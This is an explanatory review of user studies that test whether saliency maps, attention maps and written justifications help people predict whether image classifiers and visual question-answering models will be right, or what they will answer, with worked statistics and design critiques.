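# Do saliency maps help people predict an AI model's accuracy or its outputs? The conflicting user studies

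## What saliency maps show and how forecasting tasks test them

A saliency map, shown over or beside an image, marks the regions that mattered to an AI model's output. Researchers devised these maps because neural networks that label images, or answer questions about them, give answers without reasons. If a map shows people something about how the model works, it should help them predict whether the model will get an item right or which answer it will give.

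*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) found five user studies in which people forecast whether a model would be right. Saliency maps helped in two studies, did not help in two, and in the fifth helped only on items the model got wrong. When people had to forecast the model's answer itself, no study found a consistent benefit, and one found that people did worse with maps. Most of the models date from before 2023, so these results may not apply to newer ones.

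The user studies may conflict partly because of the maps and partly because of how experimenters designed the tests. Knowing what a map contains and what participants had to do helps in judging whether a result counts for or against saliency maps.

### What the models put out

An image classifier scores an image for every label on a fixed list. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that many of these studies draw on, has 1,000 labels, and a classifier trained on it usually reports the label with the highest score. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed participants a classifier for images that could contain several objects at once. It gave each of 20 classes a score between 0 and 1 and reported every class whose score passed a threshold, so the right output for a photo of a horse beside a train would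 be "horse, train".

In visual question answering (VQA), the model receives an image and a written question about it. In the usual design of the time, as described in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), one network encodes the image, another encodes the question, and the model combines the two to pick an answer, typically from a set of 1,000. A VQA model of this kind is a classifier whose labels are answers such as "no" or "red", so the same methods for drawing saliency maps work on it and on image classifiers.

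### Ways of computing a map

An attribution method is an algorithm that computes a saliency map from a trained model. Grad-CAM is the most common one in user studies; Müller found it in 57% of them.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers that detect patterns. The last convolutional layer holds many "feature maps", grids of numbers that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues use this layer because its patterns are already meaningful, such as parts of objects, and its grids still record position, which later layers lose.

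1. Choose the output $c$ to explain, for instance "dog", and take the model's raw score for it, $y^c$, before the model converts scores into probabilities.
2. For each feature map $A^k$ and each position $(i,j)$, compute the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$. This is how much the score for "dog" would move if pattern $k$ were slightly stronger at that spot.
3. Average the gradients over all $Z$ positions, which gives one weight per feature map:

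$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \left(\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}\right)}{Z}$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up position by position, and replace every negative total with zero (the function that does this has the name ReLU):

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In an invented example, two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for "dog". Where the pattern strengths are 4 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the spot lights up. Where the strengths are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6. The method changes negative totals to zero, so this spot stays dark and the map shows only the places that raise the score for "dog". For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result is a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photo.

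Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used in the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) sets out the basic version. Each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer down to the pixels. Positive relevance at a pixel means evidence for the class, and negative relevance means evidence against it.

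Perturbation methods alter the image and measure how the score changes. The simplest method covers one patch at a time. If the score drops, the patch mattered. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used a variant that keeps a set share of the image visible (20%, 40% or 50%) and searches for the portion that best preserves the model's output.

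Some VQA models contain an attention layer, which assigns weights to regions of the image before the model produces an answer. An attention map displays these weights, so it needs no attribution method. Each pair of image and question has one attention map, whereas Grad-CAM can produce a separate map for each candidate answer.

Different methods can produce quite different maps of the same decision. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with patch-covering, which they used as a reference for faithfulness, meaning how closely a map reflects what drove the model's output. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, which they reported as a good result because the rival methods did worse.

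### Location without interpretation

These maps all mark the regions that influenced the score, which people often describe as where the model "looked". They do not show how the model interpreted those regions, a limit that Müller also stresses.

Sometimes people can guess a model's answer from the part of the image that the saliency map highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a VQA model for the color of a fire hydrant that was red with a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" covered the lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered all of it. But if the question is how many people are in a picture, a map that covers the crowd would look much the same whether the model is about to answer 4 or 14.

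A map also doesn't necessarily show how strongly the model favors a label. In another demonstration, Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photo of a dog and a cat until the classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" almost none. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still accurately highlighted the cat. They presented this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust, which it is for locating cats. But the map could mislead someone trying to predict the model's output, because it can look sensible even for a label the model scores as very unlikely.

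Alqaraawi and colleagues describe two more gaps in what saliency maps show. Contrast and lighting can affect a classifier's output, but a map can't highlight them because they are properties of the whole image. A map of one image also doesn't show how much the score would fall if the highlighted feature were missing from the next image.

Knowing where a model looked can still be enough. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to separate doctors from nurses, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which was suspicious. The pattern made sense given the training photos, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Gender was a spurious cue, a feature that goes with a label in the training data without defining it. After the researchers rebalanced the photos, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The useful information in this case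 was almost entirely where the model looked. The same is true of the hydrant question but not of the head count. Here, "task fit" means the degree to which knowing where the model looked is enough to make the forecast asked for.

### Two kinds of forecast

In correctness forecasting, participants predict whether the model's answer will be right, while in output forecasting they predict the answer itself. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested both, calling the first "failure prediction" and the second "knowledge prediction". Many papers call output forecasting "forward simulation", a term from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Under their definition, the person must reproduce the model's output regardless of the true answer.

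Participants forecasting correctness choose between only two options, but they need some idea of the right answer as well as of how the model behaves. Forecasting outputs doesn't require any idea of the right answer, though there may be far more options, some of them hard to think of. For example, when asked what time it is in a picture, the VQA model that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used tended to give answers like "daytime", which few people would predict before seeing the model do it.

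Predicting a model's output and predicting whether it will be correct are the same task when there are only two possible outputs and the participant can see the right answer. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked people whether the classifier would recognize a cat (or a horse) in a photo. Participants could see whether there was a cat, so predicting that the classifier would report one meant predicting that it would be right if there was a cat and wrong if there wasn't. Müller classifies this experiment as correctness forecasting, although it asked participants about the output.

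Forecasting a model's output is equivalent to forecasting whether it is correct only when participants know the true label and there are just two possible outputs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) had participants forecast which of two classes a model would assign to photos of leaves. Non-experts cannot tell these leaves apart, and the experimenters never revealed the true labels, so participants could forecast a class without having an opinion on whether it would be a mistake. Shen and Huang told participants the correct label and that the model had got the image wrong, then asked which of five other labels it had chosen, so participants were predicting an output they already knew was incorrect.

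A participant's accuracy in either task is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the constant-guess score, which is the accuracy they would get by giving the same answer on every item. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' correctness task, participants who always predicted that the model was right would have scored 58.29%. In their output task, participants would have scored 13.4% by always answering "no", the model's most frequent answer, and 31.43% by giving the most frequent answer to each question.

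Even when the answer to one task determines the answer to the other on every item, always giving the same answer can earn different scores on the two tasks. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested people on 14 photos. The classifier correctly reported the animal in six, missed it in four, and reported an animal that wasn't there in four. Someone who always forecast that the classifier would be wrong would score 8 of 14 (57.1%), while someone who always forecast that it would report the animal would score 10 of 14 (71.4%). Participants could not have known these proportions in advance, so it would be harsh to treat either score as a pass mark, but a person could reach them without understanding anything about the model.

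### Choices that differ between experiments

Some experimenters show the map on the item that participants have to forecast. Others show maps only on study examples and remove them for the test, because they worry that the maps will leak the answer. In a photo with a dog and a cat, for example, a bright patch on the dog makes it easy to guess that the model's output is "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues measured something close to this. They showed online workers visualizations of photos containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each visualization depicted. With a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, workers picked the right one 61% of the time.

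If the map is visible at test, participants can read the label off it without learning anything general about the model. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, test people on different items from the ones they explain, using text and tables instead of images, and Colin and colleagues hide their maps at test. This makes the task harder, since people must apply what they learned from the examples they studied to new ones. It also differs from practice, where someone using a system with saliency maps would normally have the map on the screen. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried showing maps throughout, in training only, and at test only.

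Feedback means telling participants, after each forecast, what the model did. In the feedback conditions of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, people received feedback and a running score on 50 training items, then made 50 forecasts without feedback. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used the same pattern with 20 items in each phase and a simulated AI that classified time series. Whether or not people see maps, feedback teaches them about the model, such as that it is usually right, or that it tends to answer "no" when asked whether it is raining. A map then helps only if it adds to what they learn from feedback. Without feedback, a map could add more, but people have to work out for themselves what it means, and nothing corrects them if they misread it.

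Experimenters can also show or hide the model's answer. Output forecasting only makes sense with the answer hidden. Correctness forecasting can be done either way, but a person who sees a photo of a cat and the answer "dog" already knows the model is wrong. Designs that show the answer tend to measure something other than forecasting. In the agreement task of *HIVE* (2021), a set of tests for visual explanations, participants see a prediction with its explanation and rate their confidence in the prediction. This task is used to gauge confirmation bias, while in HIVE's main test participants must compare several explanations at once. Baer and colleagues similarly argue that in studies where people make decisions with an AI's help, performance can change because people trust the AI more or less, even if they understand it no better or worse.

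The last design choice is the comparison condition, usually a no-map baseline that is otherwise identical to the map condition. Hase and Bansal test the same people before and after they see explanations. Colin and colleagues object that practice alone could raise the second score, so they assign different people to each condition. They also add a control group that sees maps computed from the image alone, not from the classifier. If highlighting of any sort makes people study the pictures more carefully, this group should improve too.

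### How the mix of items changes the result

One more choice can reverse a study's headline result: how many of the test items the model gets right. Call this share $p$. A participant's overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = p \times (\text{accuracy on items the model gets right}) + (1-p) \times (\text{accuracy on items it gets wrong})$$

Suppose that, in a hypothetical study where people forecast whether a model is right, a saliency map raises their accuracy from 30% to 45% on items the model gets wrong and lowers it from 85% to 80% on items it gets right. If the model is right on half the test items, overall forecasting accuracy rises from 57.5% to 62.5%, and the researchers report that maps help. With the same people and maps but a model that is right on 90% of the items, overall accuracy falls from 79.5% to 76.5%, and they report that maps do harm. The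 map has no net effect when the model is right on 75% of the items, because the 15-point gain on a quarter of them cancels the 5-point loss on the rest. When the model is right on 90% of the items, always forecasting "right" would score 90%, well above what participants manage with or without the map.

The share of test cases that the model gets right varies widely across experiments and is rarely close to 100%.

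| Experiment | What participants forecast | Where the maps appear | Test items the model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, correctness task | Right or wrong | Training items, test items or both | 58% |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Whether the classifier reports a cat or horse | Study examples only | 43% |
| Shen and Huang | Which of five wrong labels the model chose | Test item | 0% |
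| Colin and colleagues, ImageNet photos | Which of two classes the model chose | Study examples only | About 50% |

Experimenters include so many errors because a strong model usually outputs the true label. On an ordinary test set, people could therefore forecast its outputs well just by naming what they see. Hase and Bansal balance their items by model correctness to block that strategy. But a balanced test set gives errors far more weight than they have in everyday use of an accurate model.

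A map can also improve people's forecasts on items the model gets wrong just by making them more suspicious. In the invented example, people without the map forecast an error on 30% of the wrong items and 15% of the right ones. With the map, the figures are 45% and 20%. The gap widens from 15 points to 25, so the map helps them tell the two apart. If both figures had risen by 15 points, people would have been more suspicious but no better at telling right items from wrong ones, and their overall accuracy would still have improved on a test set made up mostly of errors. Distinguishing these cases requires separate results for right and wrong items.

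The formula applies at a different $p$ only if people's accuracy on each kind of item stays the same, and with feedback it probably wouldn't. Someone who learns over 50 trials that the model is nearly always right will start to forecast "right" more often, with or without a map.

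## Experiments on forecasting whether a question-answering model will be right

Four user studies have tested whether explanations help people forecast if a VQA model will answer correctly, and their main results conflict. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no benefit from saliency maps or any other explanation they tried. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) reported that explanations raised people's accuracy by 12.5 points on VQA and by 29 points on a related task. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) found a significant gain only on questions the model got wrong. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) found no gain from ordinary attention maps, but a gain of about 3 points when a second kind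 of map was added.

The studies conflict mostly because they showed participants different things along with the saliency map. The clearest gains came when people also saw written sentences or maps of likely errors. Ordinary saliency maps alone made no measurable difference in two of the studies, and a third reports too little about its map-only group to tell whether the maps helped.

### What people expect before they see a map

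*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the 2018 study, measured what people expect of a VQA model they have never seen in use. The researchers told 88 crowd workers only that the model was an AI trained to answer questions about images, then asked them to predict whether it would be right on 1,000 image-question pairs. The workers' predictions were correct 59.88% of the time, slightly below the 61.52% they would have scored by always predicting a correct answer.

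The workers were too optimistic. They forecast success on 75.46% of the items, and they had especially high hopes for counting questions, which VQA models of the time handled badly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give the plain average of people's accuracy on the items the model got right ($a$) and on those it got wrong ($b$), which was 54.24%. Together with the overall score, this is enough to work out both:

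$$0.6152\,a + 0.3848\,b = 0.5988 \qquad\qquad \frac{a+b}{2} = 0.5424$$

The solution is roughly $a = 0.79$ and $b = 0.30$. Before any training or explanation, people missed about 70% of the model's mistakes. They had much more room to improve at recognizing its mistakes than at recognizing its correct answers.

People without explanations did about as badly in two other studies, scoring 57.5% in Park and colleagues' VQA task, where the model was right on exactly half the items, and 57.18% in Ray and colleagues' experiment. Familiarity with such models seems to help. In an informal trial of a shorter task, a VQA researcher scored 80%, while a computer vision researcher who didn't work on VQA scored 60%.

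### Feedback worked and maps added nothing measurable

In a 2018 study, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried to give ordinary people some of that familiarity. They used seven questions, including "Is it raining?" and "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 images for each. Each of the 280 crowd workers worked with only one question, which made it easier to notice habits in the model's answers. The workers saw 50 training images and then 50 test images, and earned a bonus based on their score.

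In the correctness task, workers who received no feedback scored 62.66%, a little above the constant-guess score of 58.29%. Feedback during training raised the score by 13.09 points to 75.75%. Some of this gain may have come from workers learning that the model nearly always gets a particular question right, which would let them do well by forecasting success on every image. The researchers don't report what that strategy would have scored.

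This doubt applies less to the output task. Feedback raised workers' accuracy from 21.27% to 51.11%, well above the 31.43% for always guessing the model's most common answer to the question, so they had learned more than which answers were most common. The researchers paired questions with random images, and earlier work had found that about 79% of such pairs make no sense. The model has to answer anyway, so a worker might have to predict what color it would give for an umbrella that wasn't in the image. With feedback, workers learned that the model was bad at detailed counting and relied on the rough layout of the scene.

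Explanations had no such effect. Workers saw one of three kinds:

- a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves
- attention maps over the image and over the words of the question
- a Grad-CAM map for the model's most confident answer

The explanation made no statistically significant difference in either task, whether workers saw it throughout, only in training or only at test. The test-only group received no feedback, unlike the other two.

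Workers who received no feedback also did no better with explanations than without them. So even if feedback taught the other workers everything the maps could have, that can't fully explain why the maps didn't help.

A better reason for caution is the size of the groups. In the 2017 version, Chandrasekaran and colleagues assigned two people to each question in each condition, which makes only 14 people per condition. Suppose two groups of that size each make 50 forecasts per person at about 75% accuracy. The standard error of the difference between them is then at least

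$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{14 \times 50}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points, which gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. Differences in skill between people widen it further. A map that helped as much as feedback did would have stood out clearly. A benefit of 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed, and so could a harm of 3 points.

The researchers' guess about what went wrong was that people "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations, which they had found easy to do when they piloted the tasks on themselves. The 2017 version also gives a reason to be wary of aids that make training feel easier. In the output task, some people trained on groups of 4 to 16 images to which the model had given the same answer. During training, they guessed that answer 68.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for people who trained on single images. When both groups of people then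 forecast answers for single images, those who had trained on grouped images scored 41.6% and the others 51.1%.

### What a neural network could read from the same maps

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained small neural networks to forecast whether the VQA model would be right. A network given the question and general image features reached 65% accuracy. Replacing the image features with Grad-CAM maps raised accuracy to 73.14%, or about 28 more correct forecasts over the 350 test items (50 for each of seven questions). The maps therefore contained usable information about when the model would fail.

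People may not be able to use that information. The networks trained on about 81,000 examples, according to the 2017 version, while each person had 50. A link between maps and mistakes that emerges over tens of thousands of examples could be too faint to notice in 50, or too complicated to see by eye.

People who got feedback may also have learned from it most of what the maps could show them. Without maps, they averaged 75.75%, slightly more than the network scored with maps. The comparison is rough, because each person specialized in one question while the network handled all seven, and the researchers decline to say which is better.

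The other networks help interpret the null results. One that received the model's probabilities for all 1,000 answers reached 81% accuracy, the best of any. A network that received only the top five probabilities, which workers saw in the bar chart, reached just 61.43%, barely better than always guessing "right". The bar chart contained almost no useful information, so it is unsurprising that people didn't benefit from it. Their failure to benefit from Grad-CAM is more informative because its maps did contain useful information.

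### Written justifications as clues

The large gains that Park and colleagues reported come from a different kind of explanation. After their model answers a question about an image, a second component uses the image, question and answer to produce an attention map and a sentence justifying the answer. For example, when asked "Is this a healthy meal?" about one photo, the model answered "no", its sentence mentioned a hot dog and toppings, and its map covered the hot dog. The researchers trained the second component on human-written justifications. They built a similar model for activity recognition, which picks one of 397 labels, such as "mowing lawn", for what a person in a photo is doing.

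Participants then forecast whether the model had been right. They saw the image, the question, the explanation and the correct answer, but not the model's answer. Since the model was right on half the items, giving the same forecast every time would have scored 50%.

| What participants saw | Accuracy, VQA | Accuracy, activities |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Sentence only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
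| Sentence and map, from a model trained on image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Sentence and map, from a model trained on justifications | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The sentence alone accounts for 25 of the 29 points on activities and 4 of the 12.5 on VQA. The rest of the gain could come from the map, from better sentences or from both, because the version of the model with a map also wrote better sentences. Human judges rated its VQA sentences equal to or better than human-written ones 45.1% of the time, against 40.1% for the version without a map. For activities, the figures were 38.2% and 21.4%. The study had no condition with the map alone, which would have separated the two effects. Park and colleagues also report neither the number of participants nor a significance test.

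The task made the sentences unusually informative. Each one justified the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. In one error, the model labeled an activity "vacuuming", pointed to an object that resembled a vacuum cleaner and wrote a matching sentence. A participant who knew the correct activity only had to notice that the sentence was about something else. This is a sensible way to catch a mistake, but it requires knowing the correct answer, and people who already know the answer wouldn't need the model in real use.

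It's also doubtful whether the maps showed what drove the model's answer, rather than just good evidence for it. The model uses one attention layer to answer and another to explain the answer afterwards, and participants saw the map from the second. For activities, the rank correlation with the evidence people had marked in the photos was 0.39 for the map from the explaining layer and 0.01 for the map from the answering layer.

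Written justifications can also mislead people about what a model can do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave VQA models some images in grayscale but showed the same images in color to 160 participants, without telling them about the difference. The researchers chose grayscale items that the models got wrong for lack of color, and half the participants saw a written justification with each answer. Those participants rated the models higher on every ability, including recognizing colors, even though the justifications should have exposed the problem. For one of the models, which Park's team had built, the average color rating on those items was 1.71 out of 5 without justifications and 2.25 with them.

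The ratings stayed low, so people had noticed the wrong answers. But a model can guess from context that trees are green, and a fluent sentence about green trees makes it look as if the model detected them. People can evidently use a justification to catch an error, as in Park's experiment, and still end up understanding the model less accurately.

### Gains on the model's mistakes

Alipour and colleagues came closer to testing maps on their own. They divided 90 people into six groups of 15: a control group without explanations and five groups with different kinds. One of the five saw only spatial attention maps, the ordinary kind laid over the image. The questions came from a pool of 3,969 image-question pairs, from which the researchers had removed yes/no and counting questions. Each person completed as many trials as they could in up to an hour, and the total across all participants was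 10,513. People in the explanation groups alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and blocks of five without. Throughout the session, participants saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers with their probabilities after making their forecasts.

Forecasts were more accurate overall with explanations of any kind (p = 0.0001). The gain was significant when the model's answer was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061).

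That second difference was apparently a loss. *Attention-based and Causal Explanations in Computer Vision* (Alipour, 2022), a dissertation that describes the same experiment, reports that the explanation groups were less accurate than the control group when the model was right. Explanations may therefore have only made people more suspicious of the model, whether it was right or wrong. The gain may have been too large for suspicion alone to explain, but we can't tell from the p-values alone.

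Alipour offers differences in practice as another reason for the loss. The control group had no explanations to study and rate, so its members completed about 275 trials each, compared with an average of 122 in the spatial attention group and 56 in the group that saw every kind of explanation. Because participants received feedback throughout, the control group had far more chances to learn. In the early trials, the explanation groups were ahead whether the model was right or wrong. If practice is the reason, the session averages understate how much the explanations helped.

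The group with spatial attention maps, which completed 1,826 trials, is the most relevant to saliency maps. Alipour and colleagues chart each group's accuracy without stating the percentages, and their p-values compare explanations in general with no explanations, so they don't test the maps separately. However, they write that every explanation group beat the control group overall, which is some evidence that maps help on their own.

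The other groups saw much more than a saliency map. One group saw outlines of objects, a diagram of how the objects relate and short descriptions. The software selected these according to the model's attention, but people had created them beforehand for a public dataset called Visual Genome, so participants were partly reading other people's accurate accounts of the picture. Another group saw "object attention", which highlights whole objects instead of blurry patches and which Alipour reports helped the most. It relied on a different image encoder from the one the model used to answer, so it's unclear how faithful these maps were.

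The group that saw all the explanations did no better than the others, and in interviews some participants complained of too much information or of explanations that contradicted each other. Another group could redraw the attention map and see what the model answered when it used their version. They became more confident than the other explanation groups, but their forecasts were less accurate than those of people who saw only the spatial attention map.

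The significance test also deserves some suspicion. Alipour and colleagues used a chi-squared test, apparently on individual trials, and this test assumes that every trial is independent of the rest. Trials by the same person aren't, because some people are better at the task than others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's trials are. With 122 trials per person and a modest $\rho$ of 0.05 (an invented value), the divisor is about 7, and the 1,826 trials in the spatial attention group are worth about 260 independent ones. The gain on wrong answers may well be real, but it rests on 15 people per group, and p < 0.0001 makes it look more certain than it is.

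In a follow-up study, *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) had people judge which types of question a model handles best. After every four trials, participants ranked the model's performance on questions about actions, attributes, objects and counts. The researchers tested two models with 10 people per group. Everyone saw the models' top answers and confidence, and half the groups also saw attention maps.

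For the first model, the final correlation between people's rankings and the true order was 0.757 without maps and 0.805 with them (p = 0.07). For the second, a newer design that also used features of whole objects, the correlation rose from 0.611 without maps to 0.921 with them, a highly significant difference. Part of that jump comes from a weak comparison group, because people without maps did much worse on the second model than on the first, even though both models had the same true order, with actions easiest and counting hardest. The result suggests that maps can help people get a general impression of a model's strengths. However, ranking four types of question is a much coarser task than forecasting a single answer, and people had already watched the model answer the questions they ranked.

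### Why a map on the right spot misleads

Ray and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of people with and without an ordinary attention map. People's forecasts of whether the model would answer correctly were 57.18% accurate without a map and 56.87% accurate with one. Ray and colleagues also looked into why the map didn't help.

The researchers suspected that people expect the model to be right when the map highlights the relevant part of the image. To measure relevance, they used an existing dataset in which people had uncovered parts of blurred images to answer the same sort of question. They scored each map by its rank correlation with the uncovered regions. Across subsets of the items, participants forecast success more often when the maps were more relevant.

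This was not a good strategy, because average relevance was almost the same when the model was right (0.32) as when it was wrong (0.31). In one example, the model was asked what kind of truck an image showed. The truck was a dump truck, and the map highlighted it, but the model answered "pickup".

The earlier experiments contain hints of the same problem. In the 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, one worker who saw explanations remarked that the model could look at the right spot and still guess wrong. Alipour and colleagues asked people to rate how helpful each explanation was before they made their forecast. Higher ratings went with more accurate forecasts when the model was right, but with less accurate ones when it was wrong. Convincing explanations tended to lead people to forecast that the model would be right, whether or not it was.

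This result seems to conflict with the finding that explanations helped most when the model was wrong. Both can be true, because explanations could improve forecasts on mistakes in general while the most convincing ones still misled people. But the result means that participants' opinion of a map is a poor guide to whether it helps.

### Maps of likely errors

Ray and colleagues tried to fill the gap with what they call an error map, which highlights regions the model is likely to process incorrectly. They build it in two steps:

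1. They train a second network to forecast whether the VQA model will fail. It receives the image and question features, the VQA model's attention weights and the model's raw scores for the possible answers.
2. They apply Grad-CAM to this second network's "failure" output. The resulting map marks the parts of the image that pushed it towards forecasting a failure.

If the error map covers the same region as the attention map, the user should expect a mistake. In the truck example, both maps covered the vehicle. On average, error maps were more relevant when the model was wrong (0.28) than when it was right (0.209). This difference was much bigger than the one for ordinary attention maps.

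The team paired error maps with two improved attention maps. To make the first, they searched the model's attention components for the one whose relevance best separated right answers from wrong ones. To make the second, they trained a network to imitate where people look. The table adds a last column showing how much more often people forecast a failure when the model was wrong than when it was right.

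| What participants saw | Overall accuracy | Model right | Model wrong | Difference in failure forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% | 13.3 points |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% | 12.7 points |
| Selected attention map and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% | 20.0 points |
| Human-like attention map and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% | 20.3 points |

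With the selected attention map and an error map, people correctly predicted 11 percentage points more of the model's mistakes but 4.5 points fewer of its correct answers. A general tendency to predict failure more often can't explain all of this, because the gap between how often people predicted failure when the model was wrong and when it was right also grew, from 13 points to 20. With the human-like map and an error map, people got better at predicting both mistakes and correct answers.

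Overall, the gain over no map was still only about 3 percentage points. Ray and colleagues claim an improvement of 30%, which is clearly not in percentage points, and they report no significance test for the accuracies in the table. No group saw only an error map or only an improved attention map, so there is no way to tell which of the two produced the gain.

It is also unclear what an error map explains, because the map comes from the second network and not from the VQA model itself. The second network predicts the VQA model's failures with about 70% accuracy, while people who saw the error maps reached 60%. On these numbers, they would have done better to ignore the maps and use the second network's predictions.

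The researchers acknowledge this weakness. They designed their maps to be helpful and did not address whether the maps were faithful to the model's inner workings. To show that a map can score well on helpfulness without being faithful, they constructed a fake attention map, with a blob in the center of the image when the second network expected success and a random pattern when it expected failure. It scored 14.51 on their automatic measure of helpfulness, which rewards maps whose relevance differs between right and wrong answers. The real error map scored 4.93 and the ordinary attention map 0.4. The fake map contains nothing about how the model processed the image and only shows the second network's forecast as a picture. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already proposed a more direct test in 2017, showing people the score from the network that forecast failures with 81% accuracy, but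 they left that experiment for later.

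## Experiments on forecasting a classifier's output after studying explained examples

In the experiments below, people saw maps only on study examples and then forecast the model's output for new images, whereas in most of the VQA experiments they saw an explanation of the item they were making a forecast about.

Alqaraawi and colleagues give an example of what people might learn from saliency maps. Their classifier correctly labeled one photo as containing a train, and the map highlighted the rails below it. The classifier wrongly gave another photo the same label, and the map highlighted something that looked like rails. Someone who studied both examples could conclude that the classifier uses rails to detect trains, and predict that it would also give that label to a photo of an empty track.

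Saliency maps helped people a lot when a classifier relied on the background of a photo, somewhat when people had to learn how it told apart two kinds of leaves, and not at all when it confused two similar species of fox. In a fourth task, with cats and horses, people who had studied maps did slightly better than people who hadn't, but both groups scored lower than they would have by giving the same answer every time.

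### Cats and horses

Alqaraawi and colleagues recruited 64 people with a technical background and showed saliency maps to half of them. Within each half, some people saw bar charts of the classifier's top ten scores, which made four groups (a 2×2 design).

All participants saw the same 14 test photos and forecast whether the classifier would report a cat in seven of them and a horse in the other seven. Each test photo appeared beside 12 examples from the training set, which the researchers had picked because the network represented them much like the test photo. The classifier had correctly reported the animal in six of the examples, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. People in the map groups saw a map next to each example but never one of the test photo. Before forecasting, participants listed features they thought the classifier was sensitive to. They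 received £8 plus £0.50 for each correct forecast.

The researchers picked test photos with middling scores. In pilot studies, participants had found the classifier's output almost impossible to predict for photos that scored close to its threshold, and easy to predict for photos with high scores. The results therefore apply to moderately hard cases.

People with saliency maps correctly forecast the classifier's output for 60.7% of the photos, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). The difference was less than one photo per person (8.5 out of 14 instead of 7.7). With only 64 participants, a p-value this close to 0.05 is weak evidence. The bar charts made no significant difference, and people were about equally confident in all four groups.

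Participants' accuracy varied much more with what the classifier had done. The paper gives two sets of accuracy figures for cases where the classifier was wrong. Those in the results section cover all participants. The conclusion gives higher figures directly after the 60.7% for people with maps, and they appear to cover only those people. If so, the figures for people without maps can be calculated, because half the participants saw maps. For missed animals, for example, accuracy without maps would be 2 × 36.7 − 43.8 = 29.6%. The table marks these calculated figures with "≈".

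| What the classifier did | Test photos | All participants | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly reported the animal | 6 | 79.4% | ≈79.6% | ≈79.2% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 46.9% | 49.2% | ≈44.6% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 36.7% | 43.8% | ≈29.6% |
| All photos | 14 | ≈57.9% | 60.7% | 55.1% |

On this reading, most of the benefit came from the four photos in which the classifier missed the animal. People with maps were about 14 points more accurate on those, and no better on the photos the classifier got right. Similarly, the explanations tested by Alipour and colleagues helped only on questions the VQA model got wrong. But the 14-point difference comes from only four photos, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they didn't design their study to compare types of outcome. For instance, they didn't fully balance the order of the photos, and they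 included no photos in which the classifier correctly reported no animal.

Like the VQA participants, these people overestimated the model. In 67.3% of cases they predicted that the classifier would be right, but it was right on 42.9% of the photos.

### A constant guess beats both groups

Someone who always predicts that the classifier will report the animal gets 6 + 4 = 10 of the 14 photos right, or 71.4%. That is 10.7 percentage points higher than the score of the group with maps and 16.3 points higher than that of the group without.

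Participants couldn't know the mix of test photos, but they had a strong hint, because the classifier had reported the animal in nine of the 12 examples shown next to every test photo. Always forecasting that it would report the animal would have scored 71.4%. A more natural strategy is to forecast that the classifier will report a cat whenever there is one. That works well for an accurate classifier on ordinary photos, but here it would have scored only 6 out of 14, or 42.9%, because the researchers had included so many errors. Both groups scored between these two figures.

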